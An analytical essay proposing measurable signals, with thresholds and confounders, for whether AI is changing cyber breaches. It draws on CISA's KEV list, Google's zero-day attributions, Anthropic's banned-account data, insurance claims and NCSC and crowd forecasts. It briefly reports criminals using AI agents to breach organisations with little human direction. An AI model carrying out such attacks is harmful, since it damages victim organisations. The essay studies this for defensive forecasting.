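Breach reports arrive late and seldom record whether attackers used AI, so no single figure will settle the question. A better test is to choose several measures in advance, and to decide how far each would have to move to count as evidence and what besides AI could move it. Otherwise, people on either side can wait for the data and pick the figures that support their view.

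### Verizon's own list

Verizon's analysts suggest that the industry track how many malicious AI users have a higher-risk profile, how many get help with a wider range of techniques, and which requests point to unusual methods that defenders are worse at detecting and stopping.

The share of banned accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year, though better detection may explain part of the increase. A stricter measure would count only accounts rated high or critical, which made up less than 1% of accounts in Verizon's data.

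The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the number of techniques is a poor guide to danger anyway. Guru and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between that number and an account's risk score, so the number explains about 7% of the variation in the scores. Verizon has measured unusual methods only once.

All three variables describe what people ask one company's AI model to do. Testing whether the causes of breaches have changed also requires figures from the victims' side.

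### Eight signals to score

The table lists eight signals, starting with those that could change soonest. One covers flaws in AI software, because the claim that attackers now get in through victims' own AI needs a separate test. Forescout, a security company, found that four of the flaws CISA added to its KEV list in the first half of 2026, about 3%, were in AI frameworks (software for building AI applications).

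| Signal | Latest value | Change that would count | Source and next figure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors with a flaw added to the KEV list that year | 92 in 2025; 123 by late November 2026 | 185 or more | CISA, at any time | More published flaws; CISA accepting more evidence |
| AI frameworks' share of KEV additions | About 3% | 10% or more | CISA, at any time | More companies running such software |
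| Confirmed victims of one operator using AI agents | 9 in eleven days | 50 in a month, through separate openings | Responders such as CrowdStrike, at any time | Investigators finding more of the attackers' machines |
| Banned accounts using AI to move through a victim's network | 6.5% | 13% or more | Guru and colleagues; no date for a new study | Better detection; new safeguards |
| Zero-days first used by criminals | 9 of 42 attributed in 2025 | 20 or more, and a third of those attributed | Charrier and colleagues; about March 2027 | One busy gang; better attribution |
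| AI misuse involving rare techniques | Under 2.5% | 5% or more | Verizon, about May 2027, if Anthropic supplies data again | New entries in MITRE's catalogue |
| Credential abuse at any stage of a breach | 39% | 30% or less | Verizon, about May 2027 and May 2028 | Wider use of login codes; more bulk-collected campaigns |
| Insurance claims per 100 policies | Varies by insurer | Up by half in a year at three insurers | Insurers' yearly reports | New kinds of customer; one flaw in a popular product |

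The thresholds are judgements, set high enough that ordinary variation should rarely cross them. Criminals used ten zero-days in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025, an average of eight a year. If that average held, a year with 15 or more would happen by chance about once in 60 years, so 20 would be a real increase.

But attackers of every kind used more zero-days in 2026, so the criminals' count could rise just because the total did. Their share of the zero-days whose first user is known is less affected by a general rise. Computer Weekly reports that Google could say who first used 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025. Spyware companies accounted for 15, states for 12 and criminals for nine, or 21%. TechInformed notes that the criminals' share was larger than in 2023, although their count was slightly smaller.

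The number of vendors on the KEV list rose by a third in 2026, but the number of newly published flaws rose faster. The list also reflects only a small part of the exploitation risk in open-source software, according to Miggo Security findings reported in BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*. If CISA started to fill that gap, the number of vendors would jump.

Anthropic's own changes could raise or lower the figure for banned accounts. The company is adjusting its detectors to catch behaviour typical of its highest-risk users, including moving through networks, so its next sample will probably contain more of these users. It has also begun to block requests for ransomware and mass data theft on its most capable models, which may lead some of them to switch to other companies.

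The measure of rare techniques has a similar weakness. MITRE added AI-related techniques to its catalogue in October, and new entries normally have few known programs listed under them. Some ordinary uses of AI could therefore start to count as rare, unless Verizon keeps using the old catalogue.

When counting victims per operator, it matters most that the operator got into each organisation through a separate opening. The gang behind the MOVEit thefts reached a great many organisations through one flaw, without AI agents. An operator who got into 50 organisations through 50 different mistakes would be doing work that used to take a large team.

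Claims per 100 policies is the only signal in the table that measures how likely an organisation is to suffer an attack, so it would rise even if AI increased every kind of breach equally. Claims also include fraud and outages, so an insurer would have to count data breaches separately.

#### A figure nobody publishes

It would also help to know the share of breaches that began with a flaw that had no public exploit code at the time. Criminals who can't write exploits have to wait for someone to publish or sell one. If AI removes that limit, ordinary gangs should get in through such flaws more often.

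By the end of 2025, about a quarter of that year's newly numbered flaws had public exploit code or details. Responders would need to record which flaw the attacker used and when, then check whether code was public by then, but they often can't identify the flaw. Private sales of exploits would also lead to breaches through flaws with no public exploit code, so the first year's figure would serve mainly as a baseline.

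### Early signals and late ones

AI companies' reports, decoy servers, internet scans and KEV additions can change within days or weeks, but they mostly record what attackers try. Data on what happened to victims comes from annual breach reports and insurance claims, a year or more later.

Some of the fastest figures are only distantly related to breaches. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) charts flaws by the date they were published in the public register, which can be long after someone found them. The number of published flaws is also hard to predict. *Vulnerability Forecast Update* (2026), a mid-year revision of a yearly forecast, gives ranges as wide as 100,000 flaws, while the register gained only 93,450 between January and early November. A surge in published flaws shows that people, mostly defenders, are finding more of them.

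Early signals are most useful for predicting later ones. The number of flaws CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog jumped in August 2026. If that jump matters for breaches, exploitation should account for a larger share of incident responders' cases by the first half of 2027, or insurance claims should rise. If neither happens by the end of 2027, the jump probably came from CISA listing a wider range of flaws or from better reporting.

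### Allowing for trends that began before AI

The table leaves out exploitation's share of breaches because it was already rising. It went from 5% to 31% over three editions of Verizon's report, or almost nine points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 40% in the 2027 edition. A figure of 40% would therefore not show that AI had changed the causes of breaches, though many people would take it as proof.

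Comparing two groups that AI should affect differently can help isolate its effect. For phishing, the groups could be countries with different languages. Criminals could always find someone to write good English, but good Finnish was harder to find until language models could write it. Suppose phishing starts 100 breaches a year in Britain and 20 in Finland, and some years later it starts 150 and 50. If Finland's number had grown by half, as Britain's did, it would be 30, so the other 20 breaches may be due to AI.

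This method works only if the two countries' figures grew at similar rates before the AI tools appeared, which researchers would have to check first. It also misses any help AI gave to phishing in English, because it measures only the difference between the groups.

Researchers could compare types of software in the same way. AI models can read open-source code directly, while closed-source products take more work to analyze, so AI should speed up attacks on open-source software more. This comparison would be harder to interpret than the one between languages, because AI also helps open-source developers find and fix flaws, and the KEV list covers open-source software poorly.

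Insurers may have the best data for comparing victims. An insurer could ask customers whether they have the kinds of neglected portals and old applications that ARTEX tends to find, then check whether claims have risen faster among those firms than among similar firms that use only standard cloud services.

### Signs that would count against a change

Verizon's 2028 edition should be the first in which every breach happened after the spring 2026 models appeared. If exploitation is still near 30%, credential abuse at any stage is still near 39%, and claims per policy have stayed flat, then AI will not have changed the mix or number of breaches much by autumn 2027. Anyone who still believes the effect is large would have to argue that investigators are missing breaches caused by AI, and explain how to find them.

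Other results would count against narrower claims. If the total number of zero-days kept rising while criminals used between five and ten a year, the new skill would not be spreading from states and spyware companies to criminals. If gangs known to use AI agents gained victims no faster than other gangs, the agents would probably be replacing human work without adding to it. If the early signals rose but the late ones did not, that would suggest that AI is producing more attempts and that ordinary defences are stopping them.

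AI could do serious harm without changing these signals. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help attackers build self-spreading programs that damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Under Verizon's definitions, a worm that destroyed files without copying them to anyone would cause incidents but no breaches.

### How forecasts have fared

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published forecasts on AI and cyberattacks since January 2024. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years. The NCSC expected attackers to use AI to improve existing methods and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. Both judgements have held up well.

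The NCSC also expected AI to help most with deception, but that prediction looks weaker. Phishing's share of Verizon's breaches didn't change, and the users Anthropic banned mostly wanted help with malware. The NCSC may still be right about fraud against individuals, which breach reports leave out.

The NCSC's main prediction, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, is nearly impossible to test. The NCSC proposed that increases in volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. But attacks were already increasing, so any bad year would have met those criteria.

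In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks, and to increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Google's figures for 2026 fit this, though they also show more zero-days. The NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027. The attack Google reported in November 2026 apparently ran without human direction, but it was noisy and used a known flaw, so the NCSC could fairly say it wasn't advanced. British government analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so it would not be surprising if one such judgement proved clearly wrong.

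More recent NCSC warnings are easier to check. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) summarises one from May, which urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates. Disclosures in August were more than double January's. In June the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The 75% in that title is a share of just over 200 incidents that the NCSC managed, not of all attacks.

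#### Forecasting platforms

Forecasters on public platforms have mostly thought dramatic AI attacks unlikely, and they have been right on the questions settled so far. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether such an attack would happen before 2025. The final crowd forecast was 0.4%, and the answer was no. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The final forecast from its 67 forecasters was 4%, and the answer was again no.

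These results are weak evidence about breaches. RAND's question excluded pure espionage and data theft that didn't disrupt operations, so it left out most of the cases where AI is proven to have played a part. Two correct answers on unlikely events are also little evidence of skill, since someone who answered "no" to everything would have done just as well.

Vague wording also makes a signal hard to judge. Only three forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), and they put the chance for 2025 at 19%. The GTG-1002 campaign came to light that November, but reasonable people could disagree about whether an attack on about 30 targets was large-scale.

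Forecasters can also underestimate AI's skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, who were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Their median forecast for the best AI score at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. Their median forecasts for four other tests were mostly close. One reason Epoch AI suggests for the low Cybench forecast is that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would bring scrutiny.

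Loosely worded company predictions are hard to prove wrong. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, forecast "early indications of autonomous attacks" for 2026, as Channel Dive reported. The ARTEX attacks and the six-hour credential theft both fit that forecast, but much lesser incidents might too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) takes a more demanding approach, with risk models for nine kinds of AI-aided attack and estimates from a panel of experts. Such estimates can be compared with later data step by step.

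#### Forecasts of losses

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts predicted the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI. They answered once assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the last column shows future losses if they kept growing at that rate.

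| Year | Slow AI progress, median expert | Rapid AI progress, median expert | Growth of 2022–2025 continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The experts expect rapid AI progress to raise 2031 losses by about half. But if losses kept growing at the old rate, they would exceed even the experts' forecast for rapid progress, so losses of $70 billion in 2031 would not show that AI was responsible. Many of the experts named AI-enabled deception as a main driver. Much of that is fraud against individuals, so the FBI's total is a weak signal of how attackers get into organisations.

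### Three questions that could be settled

A good forecast question specifies the source that will settle it, a date, and what happens if the source changes its method or stops publishing. The three questions below use signals from the table.

1. Will Google's review of zero-days exploited in 2026 link at least 20 of them, and at least a third of those it attributes to any kind of group, to confirmed or likely financially motivated groups? The first published version counts. The question is void if Google publishes no review by 30 June 2027.

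2. Will Verizon's 2028 *Data Breach Investigations Report* put credential abuse at any stage, the figure that stood at 39% in the 2026 edition, at 30% or less? If Verizon changes the definition, the answer depends on a figure recalculated on the 2026 basis, and the question is void if Verizon gives none.

3. Will CISA, the FBI, the NCSC, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft or Sophos publish a report during 2027 confirming that one operator's AI agents took data from at least 50 organisations within 30 days? Victims reached through the same flaw or the same supplier count as one. The report must cite recovered prompts, agents' transcripts or an AI company's records as evidence that AI was involved.

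The second question has to say which measure the 39% comes from, because Verizon publishes a similar figure, 36%, for the use of stolen credentials in all breaches. Otherwise, readers would disagree about the answer if one measure were 31% and the other 28%. A question about additions to the KEV list should say whether removed entries count, since CISA sometimes removes flaws. It dropped one in 2025 for lack of evidence, according to Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026).

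The evidence rule in the third question is stricter than RAND's. RAND accepted credible reporting that described an attack as "AI-enabled" or something similar. Under a rule like that, the 2026 headlines about Verizon's 31% could have helped settle a question about AI, even though Verizon had not counted any AI-enabled breaches.
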